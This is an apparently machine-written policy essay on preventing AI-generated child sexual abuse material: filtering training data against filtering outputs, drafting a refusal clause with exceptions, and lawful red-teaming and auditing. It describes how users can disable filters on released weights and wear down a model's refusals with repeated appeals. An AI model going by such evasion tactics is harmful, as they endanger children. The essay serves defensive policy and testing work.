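| | Removing children from training data | Filtering outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Checking the whole dataset before training | Checking each picture for as long as the service runs |
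| Correcting a mistake | Requires retraining the model | Requires changing the filter |
| After the weights are public | Users can undo it with further training | Users can switch it off |
| Ordinary pictures of children | Harder to make, or less accurate | Still available |
| Where apparent age matters | Every training picture with a person in it | Sexual pictures only |

Checking outputs can take far less computing time than checking training data. The fastest of the best detectors takes 0.17 seconds per picture. Grok produced roughly 4.6 million images in eleven days, and one processor running this detector could have checked them in about nine. The same processor would need ten years to label two billion training pictures. In that time, it could check about twelve years of Grok's output if Grok kept producing images at the same rate. The developer also has to repeat part of the labelling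 for each new dataset.

Filtering training data and filtering outputs depend on the same uncertain judgment about who looks under 18, but errors in training data have wider effects. If an output filter wrongly classifies a 20-year-old as a minor, it blocks one sexual picture of her, and a reviewer can reverse the decision. Wrongly removing many 20-year-olds from training data changes how the model draws young adults in every setting. A safety margin therefore does much more damage in training data. Removing everyone who looks under 25 would exclude a large share of images of students, athletes and young parents, whereas an output filter applies the margin only to sexual requests.

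If a company changes its definition of a child, it can apply the new one to outputs immediately, but a model trained on filtered data reflects the old definition until the company trains another. Filtering the data doesn't require access to users' requests, and its effects remain in a released model until someone deliberately reverses them. Kale and colleagues consider content moderation infeasible for open-source deployments, which leaves developers of such models few alternatives to filtering the data.

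### Does partial filtering still add a layer?

A defender of data filtering can reply that no safeguard has to work alone. A hosted service can combine filtered data with output checks and account bans, and each extra request gives it another chance to notice an offender, though offenders can spread their requests over several accounts. Thorn adds that cleaner data makes a model less likely to produce abusive content in response to an innocent request. That benefit doesn't depend on stopping determined offenders, so it is a good reason to accept imperfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues did not test filtering together with other safeguards.

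Filtering the training data may also make an output filter less effective. In the glasses test, filtering made the children look about 15 instead of about 8, and age estimators are weakest near 18. Suppose an output filter blocks sexual pictures of anyone it estimates to be under 21, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 years. It would miss 0.06% of figures who look 8 and 6.7% of those who look 15. If the model with filtered training data produced a figure who looks 15 in 23% of attempts, about 1.5% of all attempts would result in a picture that gets past the output filter. Without data filtering, only 0.06% would, even if the model produced a figure who looks 8 every time.

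These numbers are only illustrative. Real estimators make more large errors than a bell curve predicts, and the pictures that got through would show teenagers instead of young children. But a developer shouldn't assume that adding a data filter lowers the total number of missed minors. It should retest the output filter on the new model and may need to raise the threshold. Raising it to 25 would reduce the share of attempts that got past both layers to about 0.14%.

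For a hosted service that bans adult sexual content, the better choice is to remove that content from the training data and keep the children. The service loses nothing it wants to offer, and its output filter catches some of what the data filter missed. A service that offers adult sexual content has a stronger reason to remove children, at least from the training data of the model that generates it. With open weights, no choice of training data is enough, so the developer also has to decide whether to release the model.

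A developer could write:

> We search all training data for CSAM, remove what we find and report it. We do not knowingly train any image model on both adult sexual content and pictures of people who appear to be under 18. For each dataset, we publish the share of such pictures that our detectors miss in a labelled sample and estimate how many remain. We filter the outputs of every model we host. We do not release the weights of any model we trained on adult sexual content.

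## Write exceptions and a purpose clause

The clauses so far define what content a company should refuse. A filter that applied them crudely could block a sex-education leaflet or a survivor's memoir, because both discuss minors and sex. The company therefore also has to write down what its rule permits, and decide whether reviewers may depart from the wording when following it would protect nobody. Legal philosophers have debated this second question for decades, often using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

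### Rules and standards

H.L.A. Hart introduced the park rule in 1958. He thought it had a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as bicycles and roller skates. Lon Fuller replied with a working military truck that patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but banning it seems pointless. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply the rule without asking what it is for.

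In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) finds another of Fuller's examples clearer. A railway station forbids sleeping so that homeless people won't live there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. He is plainly asleep, so the rule's wording clearly covers him, but applying it to him would be wrong.

More exact wording can make this worse. The U.S. Code defines "vehicle" as any contrivance people can use for transport on land, and Blackman (2010), in *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, points out that this includes wheelchairs and baby carriages. A content rule that banned all nudity of anyone under 18 would be just as exact and would block a doctor's drawing of a child's rash.

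Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why this keeps happening. A rule is a generalisation that rarely fits its purpose perfectly. A minimum driving age of 16 is over-inclusive because it excludes some responsible 15-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it admits some reckless adults. If officials set the age limit aside whenever it gives the wrong answer, they are treating it as a rule of thumb rather than a real rule.

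A *standard* states the aim and leaves the details to whoever applies it. An order telling a police officer to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule, while an order to "ensure safe driving" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers supply the details before people act or a judge supplies them afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

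A service that handles millions of requests has good reason to pay more for precise rules. If a precise rule costs $200,000 more to write and test but saves ten cents of review per case, it pays for itself after two million cases. Precise rules also give critics something to contest. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if a model's only rule were "be helpful and safe", people couldn't debate which content it should refuse, because the model would decide.

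A standard follows the purpose more closely, but its results vary with the person applying it. In an experiment on the park rule, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, found that the text influenced people's decisions more than the purpose did. People gave more weight to the purpose, and less to the text, when the conditions favoured spontaneous judgment over analysis. If content reviewers behave similarly, one rushing through a queue and one with time to consider an appeal may disagree about the same evidence.

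### A model clause

A service that allows adult sexual content could use precise tests for most cases and add a limited standard for cases its drafters didn't foresee:

> 1. A minor is anyone under 18, real or invented.
>
> 2. We do not sexualise anyone who is a minor, who looks like a minor, or whom the request, the text or the source work presents as a minor. This applies even if an adult age is stated.
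>
> 3. We also refuse realistic sexual pictures of anyone whose estimated age is below our published threshold.
>
> 4. Content sexualises a person if it shows them in sexual activity or a sexual pose, describes a sexual act involving them in graphic detail, or presents their body or behaviour as sexually appealing. Nudity, the topic of sex or a report of abuse is not enough on its own.
>
> 5. We allow material about minors that does not sexualise them, including sex education, medical information, testimony, news, literature and family pictures. If a medical picture generated on this service shows a child's nudity, it must be a schematic drawing.
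>
> 6. The purpose of this clause is to prevent harm to children. We may refuse sexual content that causes such harm in a way paragraphs 1 to 4 do not cover. We never use this purpose to allow content that those paragraphs prohibit.

Strictly speaking, most of paragraph 5 is redundant, because paragraph 2 doesn't ban non-sexualising material. Paragraph 5 is still useful because it makes clear to reviewers and the people who train classifiers that a mention of children and sex isn't enough to justify a refusal. It also stops reviewers from stretching the purpose in paragraph 6 to cover a leaflet.

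The word "including" matters because lawyers sometimes infer that a list excludes whatever it leaves out. Without it, the clause might suggest that the company bans a museum catalogue. Hart thought that nobody could list every exception to a legal rule in advance. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, develops a logic in which this is true and rules can still bind people. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, rejects Hart's further claim that legal rules must always be open to being set aside. The model clause uses both views by leaving the list of permitted non-sexual material open but allowing no unwritten exceptions for sexual content about minors.

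Published policies are less explicit. Anthropic exempts authorised security research from its hacking rules and disclosed parody from its impersonation rules, but lists no exceptions to its child-safety rules. OpenAI lets its models discuss sexual content involving minors in non-graphic educational contexts and in personal accounts of harm, if they keep "a factual tone". This exception doesn't mention medical pictures or literature, though in OpenAI's example the model refuses to write a sexual story and offers one about the psychological and legal consequences instead.

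### Eight cases

| Case | Deciding paragraph | Verdict | Does it serve the protective intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-education leaflet for 13-year-olds, with labelled diagrams | 5 | Allow | Yes |
| Survivor's memoir of abuse at age nine | 4 and 5 | Allow, without graphic detail | Mostly |
| Novel that reports a child's abuse without eroticising it | 4 and 5 | Allow | Yes |
| Paediatric illustration of a rash | 5 | Allow as a schematic drawing | Yes, at some cost to doctors |
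| Family beach photograph in which a parent brightens the sky | 5 | Allow | Yes |
| Sexual story about a character declared adult but written as a child | 2 | Refuse | Probably |
| Novel with a graphic sex scene between two 17-year-olds | 2 and 4 | Refuse | Doubtful |
| Sexual audio in a childlike voice, with a stated adult age | 6 | Refuse | Yes |

The leaflet is the easiest case. It discusses sex and shows anatomy but presents nobody as sexually appealing. Children who know the right words can more easily report abuse, so an exception limited to adult readers would exclude the people who need the leaflet most.

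The memoir is harder because a precise account can also be graphic. A survivor writing a police statement may have to specify what the abuser did, since the charge can depend on it. She can name an act in plain anatomical terms without writing a graphic scene, and the service should help her do so. OpenAI's requirement of a factual tone suits such a statement better than a memoir, whose author has every right to sound angry. A company should therefore apply that requirement to what its model adds, not to the survivor's own writing.

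A novelist may also need to show that an abuser desires a child. The passage can report his desire without inviting the reader to share it, but a classifier that scores single sentences may miss the difference. A reviewer has to consider the whole passage, and two careful readers may still disagree. In such cases, the model can suggest a version that leaves out the sexual detail and keeps the consequences for the child.

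The exception in the paediatric illustration is deliberately narrower than its purpose. Doctors might learn more from a realistic picture than from a diagram, but a general-purpose service can't verify who is asking or control how the picture is later used or shared.

In the sixth case, the stated adult age doesn't outweigh the childlike portrayal, so the service refuses. Refusing an illustrated version would clearly serve the rule's protective purpose. For text alone, whether refusal serves that purpose depends partly on normalisation, for which the evidence is weak.

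The scene between two 17-year-olds resembles the passenger asleep in the station. The rule clearly covers it, but the refusal may not protect any child, because the scene is fiction and contains only text. A company can defend the refusal by arguing that models apply one clear age line more reliably than a set of literary exceptions, but it should admit that the refusal hurts this novelist.

The clause doesn't cover the childlike voice because its drafters were thinking of pictures and text, and a voice doesn't "look" like anyone. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this risk "open texture", meaning that even a precise term can become vague when an unexpected case arises. Here the purpose in paragraph 6 justifies a refusal, because a listener can't tell whether a synthetic voice imitates a real child's.

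### What counts as sexualising

In six of the eight cases, everyone agrees the person is under 18. The verdict depends on whether the content sexualises them, so a perfect age estimator wouldn't help. Companies usually define "sexualise" less carefully than "minor". Anthropic gives an exact age but doesn't explain "sexualize" in its child-safety rules. OpenAI prohibits "sexualizing children" separately from CSAM, which suggests the word covers more than explicit material but doesn't settle how much more.

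The test in paragraph 4 is how the content presents the person. It begins with fairly clear signs, such as sexual activity, and ends with "sexually appealing", which still requires judgment. A definition based on viewers' reactions would be far too broad, since a school photograph might arouse someone. One based on the user's intention would make the result for the same picture depend on a motive that the service can't observe. A list of garments fails here, as it does for edited photographs, because it also covers a family at the beach.

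In the Grok episode, researchers had checked by hand that the people in their 101 images of children were clearly minors, so whether an image broke a given rule depended almost entirely on whether that rule counted swimwear and underwear as sexual.

In this invented example, a service handles 100,000 innocent pictures of obvious children, 5,000 explicit pictures of adults and 200 pictures that sexualise a minor. Its test for sexualisation wrongly flags 1% of the innocent pictures, misses 20% of the pictures that sexualise a minor and correctly flags all the explicit pictures of adults. Its age test wrongly flags 10% of the adults as minors and misses 5% of the minors in the 200 sexualised pictures.

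| | Test for sexualisation | Age test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals it causes | 1,000 | 500 |
| Extra sexualised minors caught if this test were perfect | 38 | 8 |

If the two tests make independent errors, together they catch 200 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 152 of the 200 pictures (second row). A perfect age test would raise this to 160, and a perfect test for sexualisation would raise it to 190. A company that spent its whole budget on age estimation would therefore be improving the test that can add less to the total.

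Whether the test for age or the test for sexualisation causes more wrong refusals depends on the service. With these error rates, the test for sexualisation causes more only if innocent pictures of children outnumber sexual pictures of adults by more than ten to one. On a platform for adult content, mistakes about age would probably cause more. On a service that also bans adult sexual content, age matters much less, so most decisions under the child-safety rule depend on the meaning of "sexualise".

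The two mistakes also feel different to users. If the service rejects a father's beach photograph of his daughter, he feels accused of sexualising her, which is far worse than being told that a figure's age is in doubt. In doubtful cases, the service should say only that it couldn't process the picture.

Companies can reduce the vagueness with worked examples. OpenAI pairs acceptable and unacceptable answers to requests near a boundary to show where it lies. For this subject, short, neutral descriptions, each with a verdict and a reason, would show the boundary without reproducing harmful material.

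### A purpose that only widens refusals

Under paragraph 6, a reviewer may cite the purpose to refuse more sexual content, but never to allow more. This reverses a common intuition about rules. In Schauer's example of a restaurant that bans dogs, a manager who admits a well-behaved guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who extends the ban to bears and pigs.

But Schauer notes that this intuition rests on a view about which official mistakes are worse. When a police officer widens a rule, someone may face a penalty for conduct that the rule didn't forbid. When a company widens this one, a user doesn't get a picture or story, which is usually a smaller harm than failing to recognise a minor. That justifies the reversal for refusals, but not for bans or reports under paragraph 6, because those penalise users for breaking a rule they couldn't have read.

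The main argument for the asymmetry is that it makes exceptions harder to argue for. Users can claim to be novelists, therapists or researchers, and the service usually can't check. If the service allowed sexual content about minors for a good enough purpose, users could answer each refusal with another argument. If a model wrongly accepted 1% of these arguments, independently of one another, a user who made 50 would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI likewise instructs its models not to let users' messages, including moral appeals, influence how they interpret higher-ranking rules.

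Schauer similarly argues that we must sometimes accept a bad result from judges and police officers, because the alternative is to let them rewrite rules to achieve what they think, perhaps mistakenly, is best. The argument is stronger for a model, which has only the user's account and can't get evidence from anyone else. Paragraph 5 also limits what honest users lose, because it already allows the leaflet, the memoir and the novel about abuse.

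The drawback is unpredictability. "Harm to children" is a standard, and a nervous reviewer could find a remote harm in almost any sexual content. For example, two 40-year-olds in an erotic story might reminisce about how they met at school, and a reviewer could claim that the memory normalises sex between pupils. The story does not sexualise a minor, and its author could not have foreseen the refusal. A reviewer who cites paragraph 6 should therefore have to name a specific harm, such as the possible use of a real child's voice, and explain how the content causes it.

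The asymmetry also rules out one kind of appeal. The writer of the scene between two 17-year-olds can argue that the passage isn't graphic, but she can't argue that refusing it protects nobody, even if she is right. Reviewers could not make an exception for her, but the company could partly address the problem by collecting refusals like hers and deciding, with time and outside advice, whether to amend the clause for everyone.

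The company should treat refusals under paragraph 6 the same way. Within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, it would either add the new case to the numbered tests or stop refusing such content. Paragraph 2 would then explicitly cover the childlike voice, and the next user could read about it in advance. OpenAI compares its document to a constitution that needs case law to settle what its drafters didn't foresee. The comparison holds only if the company publishes its rulings, since users can't follow or challenge rulings they never see.

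## Test and audit the rule without illegal test material

A company can test most content filters by collecting examples of what they should block and counting how many get through. Collecting sexual images of minors is illegal in most countries, so the company has to estimate its filter's errors from lawful material unless it gets official permission to test more directly.

### Why testers risk prosecution

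Developers usually look for weaknesses by *red teaming*, in which testers act as hostile users and try to make a model break its rules. According to OpenAI, US law forbids red teaming with CSAM, "even simulated". OpenAI's claim is slightly broader than the case law, because the Supreme Court has protected some synthetic images that are neither obscene nor of a real child. But this protection is of little use to testers, because they can't know in advance whether an output will be obscene or resemble a real child.

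Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that no federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce such images. An engineer at Thorn told her that Thorn would do more of this testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. Developers of text models have more freedom, though obscenity law still applies to what their testers generate.

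The ban also prevents companies from comparing results. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that filters of this kind have no public benchmark, so each company designs its own test.

### Authorised testers in the UK

The UK has begun to create a legal route for such tests. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to several offences, including making indecent images of children and possessing a CSA image-generator. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but until ministers make those regulations, a developer who runs such tests takes the same risk as before.

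The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that developers can't find out when their safeguards fail if the law blocks them from testing. Ministers could attach conditions to each authorisation to test, charge fees, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament would have to approve the regulations but not the choice of testers.

A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions both AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. If ministers authorised only developers, the public would still depend on companies' accounts of their own products. A UK defence also wouldn't protect a company from prosecution in the US if its testers worked there or stored the results on American servers.

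### Safe-harbour proposals in the United States

A *safe harbour* is a legal protection for people who meet stated conditions. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Mithani that the most useful federal step would be a narrow safe harbour law for companies that red team their models for CSAM. The Department of Justice could instead promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either.

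The Grok episode revived the idea in January 2026. A technology policy researcher's CNA commentary, *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*, called on Congress to hold hearings and write a safe harbour for responsible testing.

Offenders could pose as safety researchers, so Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That is reasonable, but it leaves out independent researchers, whose results the public has most reason to trust. She has also heard the objection that a safe harbour would help big technology companies when Congress ought to punish them, but the current law gives those companies an excuse for not finding their own failures.

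States can't solve the problem alone. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but Mithani notes that this doesn't protect testers from stricter federal law. In New York, OpenAI has backed the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would protect "proactive actions designed to detect, classify, monitor and mitigate" harmful AI-generated content. It is unclear whether those actions include deliberately generating test images, or whether the bill has become law. Testers in New York have reason to want this protection because, according to Newsday, a state budget bill made it a felony to create or possess digitally generated CSAM.

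Congress has considered narrower protections. congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) summarises a bill that would limit civil liability for developers who follow a NIST framework for screening training data. The bill wouldn't cover tests of a finished model or protect developers from prosecution. The Senate has passed another bill, which BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes as protecting approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. That bill wouldn't help AI testers either, but it suggests that lawmakers can specify who may hold the material and for what purpose.

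### What lawful tests can and can't show

**Harmless proxies.** A proxy test replaces the illegal combination with a harmless one, such as the child wearing glasses in the study by Creţu and colleagues. A company can test a filter in the same way by temporarily setting it to refuse any picture of a person who looks under 18 and is wearing a hat. Testers can then generate thousands of ordinary pictures and check whether the filter combines the two signals correctly. It should refuse a picture of a boy in a hat but allow one of a bareheaded boy next to his grandfather in a hat. Testers can also check what happens when the age estimator finds no face.

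This test can find mistakes in the filter's logic, but it can't show whether sexual poses or framing change the estimated age, because a hat would not have the same effect. It also can't show how well the filter works against determined offenders, because nobody has a strong motive to obtain the harmless images used in the test.

A company can test the two signals separately, using non-sexual pictures of people whose ages it knows for the age signal and lawful pictures of adults for the sexual-content signal. Suppose the age signal catches 90% of minors and the sexual-content signal catches 90% of sexual pictures. If both rates hold for sexual pictures of minors, a filter that needs both signals catches between 80% of them, if the signals miss different pictures, and 90%, if they miss the same ones.

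That range is narrow enough to be useful, but separate tests can't show that the rates hold. If hidden faces and unusual poses reduced the age test's catch rate to 50% in sexual pictures, the filter would catch at most half of the violations, even though the company's two test results would still be 90%.

A partial check is to run the age estimator on portraits and explicit pictures of the same consenting adults, all of whom are, and look, well over 30. If the estimates are three years higher for the explicit pictures, the company should consider a wider safety margin. It would still be guessing that estimates for teenagers shift by a similar amount.

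A filter that makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. So a filter with a perfect score on 300 pictures could still miss about one minor in 100.

**Agreement among raters.** Trained raters can separately judge the same set of non-sexual images, including generated ones, of people who look about 16 to 20. If they often disagree, the company's instructions are probably too vague. Using non-sexual images keeps the test lawful and spares the raters exposure to abuse material. But high agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, and they may agree less when an image is explicit and they have a long queue to finish.

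The company can take a random sample of refused requests and have reviewers decide which refusals were mistakes. This is the best way to find out how often it wrongly turns away nurses, survivors and adults who look young. The sample won't include missed minors, because the filter let those requests through. If the filter blocked a finished picture, the company may already hold an illegal image, so reviewers should start with the written request and pass suspected CSAM to the team that handles reports.

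**Tests by an authorised partner.** A developer can also give its detector to an organisation that may lawfully hold abuse material. The partner runs the detector on that material and returns only the results. This measures both signals together on real cases, which none of the other methods can do. Thorn relies on such partners, though its engineer told Mithani that waiting for their feedback slows the work. Developers in the United States have little choice of partner because NCMEC is the only group with federal authorisation to handle CSAM. The method also doesn't test generators, and a partner's collection may not resemble the newest image models' output.

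### Why most alerts are wrong

Even a filter that does well in these tests can produce mostly false alerts, because violations are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 200 break the rule. If its filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests, it will flag 190 violations and 9,998 permitted requests.

| | Violations | Other requests | Total |
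|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 9,998 | 10,188 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,802 | 989,812 |

Only 190 of the 10,188 alerts (about 1.9%) are correct. For half of its alerts to be correct without missing more violations, the company would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 1% to about 0.02%.

If half the examples in a supplier's test set were violations, 99% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct, and the supplier could truthfully advertise that much better figure. Companies that adopt outside tools, such as the one announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* in November 2026, therefore need to measure what share of alerts is correct in their own traffic.

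Refusing all 10,188 requests may be acceptable, since 99% of innocent requests still go through. Automatically banning the users who sent them would not be acceptable, because about 53 of these requests are innocent for every violation. A person has to review the alerts before a ban, and one review may not be enough. The next table assumes that each reviewer recognises 95% of violations, wrongly confirms 2% of innocent requests and makes errors independently of the others.

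| Evidence | Violations confirmed | Innocent requests confirmed | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 190 | 9,998 | 1.9% |
| One reviewer agrees | 181 | 200 | 47% |
| Two reviewers agree | 171 | 4 | 98% |

With one reviewer, more than half of the bans would still be mistakes. Adding a second reviewer requires only about 380 more reviews, but it also means missing some violations. In practice, a young-looking adult who misleads one reviewer will often mislead the next, so the true figure for two reviewers would be below 98%.

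The same arithmetic applies to reports. Anthropic explains that US platforms must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC when they have "actual knowledge" of it. An unreviewed alert with a 2% chance of being right seems a poor basis for such knowledge. But failing to report can break the law, so a cautious company will report doubtful cases too. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, predicted that platforms would report all AI-generated material, lawful or not, and overload a system that was then receiving more than 30 million reports a year. A mistaken report also has a lasting effect on the user, because companies must now preserve the reported material for a year.

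Red teams can add to investigators' workload. Under current practice, a company that accidentally produces illegal content during a test has to report it, according to Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, has written a standard report template that explains the test and states that there is no typical suspect or victim, so investigators don't mistake the report for an urgent case.

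The ten missed violations are harder to study than the false alerts. They are spread among 989,812 unflagged requests, so a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A company will find more by sampling heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold, though it then has to adjust its estimate to account for the oversampling. This method will still miss most violations with very low scores.

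### What an outside auditor should see

An auditor should be able to check how the company applies its rule as well as what the rule says.

| Item | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|
| Definition | Whether reviewers and classifiers use the published definition, including for invented people |
| Thresholds | The scores that lead to a refusal, a review, a ban or a report, and the reasons for choosing them |
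| Rater instructions | Whether raters who follow them separately reach the same answers |
| Error rates by group | Missed minors and wrongly flagged adults by age, sex, skin tone and image style, with sample sizes |
| Appeals | How many users appealed, how many succeeded and how long it took |
| Changes over time | The date of each change to the model, definition or threshold, and test results before and after |

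Companies publish much less than this. Thorn's progress report, by Portnoff and Simpson, looked for gaps between promises and practice only at companies that had agreed to that analysis. Mistral AI chose not to disclose how well its classifiers perform. Metaphysic said it had audited all its datasets and found no CSAM, which is plausible for a company that uses film studios' own footage, but is weak evidence without the detector's miss rate.

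The companies' own pages have similar gaps. OpenAI gives no error rates, thresholds or figures on appeals. Anthropic suggests that developers keep logs for transparency reports but doesn't specify what to record. Outsiders can learn from these pages that safeguards exist, but not how many minors the safeguards miss or which adults they wrongly refuse.

Publishing a count of failures wouldn't be enough. Tech Coalition notes that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million. It adds that a rising count may reflect better testing instead of a worse model. This is true, but companies could use that explanation for any bad result. An auditor can check it by running the same private set of lawful tests each year, because harder tests can't be the reason for a rise in failures on that set.

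Full publication has risks too. Kale and colleagues warn that details of safeguards can lead offenders to the weakest models. A company could publish its definition, age thresholds, error rates and appeal figures, and show the auditor its rater instructions in confidence. Kale and colleagues also call for "image-free auditing". In one version, the auditor would receive the scores and decisions for a random sample of requests, without any pictures, and recalculate the company's figures. This would expose arithmetic errors or selective reporting, but the auditor would still have to trust the company's judgment of which pictures showed minors.

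Independent researchers need permission even for lawful tests, because companies' terms of service can forbid such tests. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for this work. HackerOne, which runs programmes for outside security testers, has since written a standard promise that companies can adopt. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that adopters agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to exempt them from some terms of service. This could protect a researcher who runs the hat test on a company's public model, but not anyone who generates CSAM, because a company can't waive criminal law.
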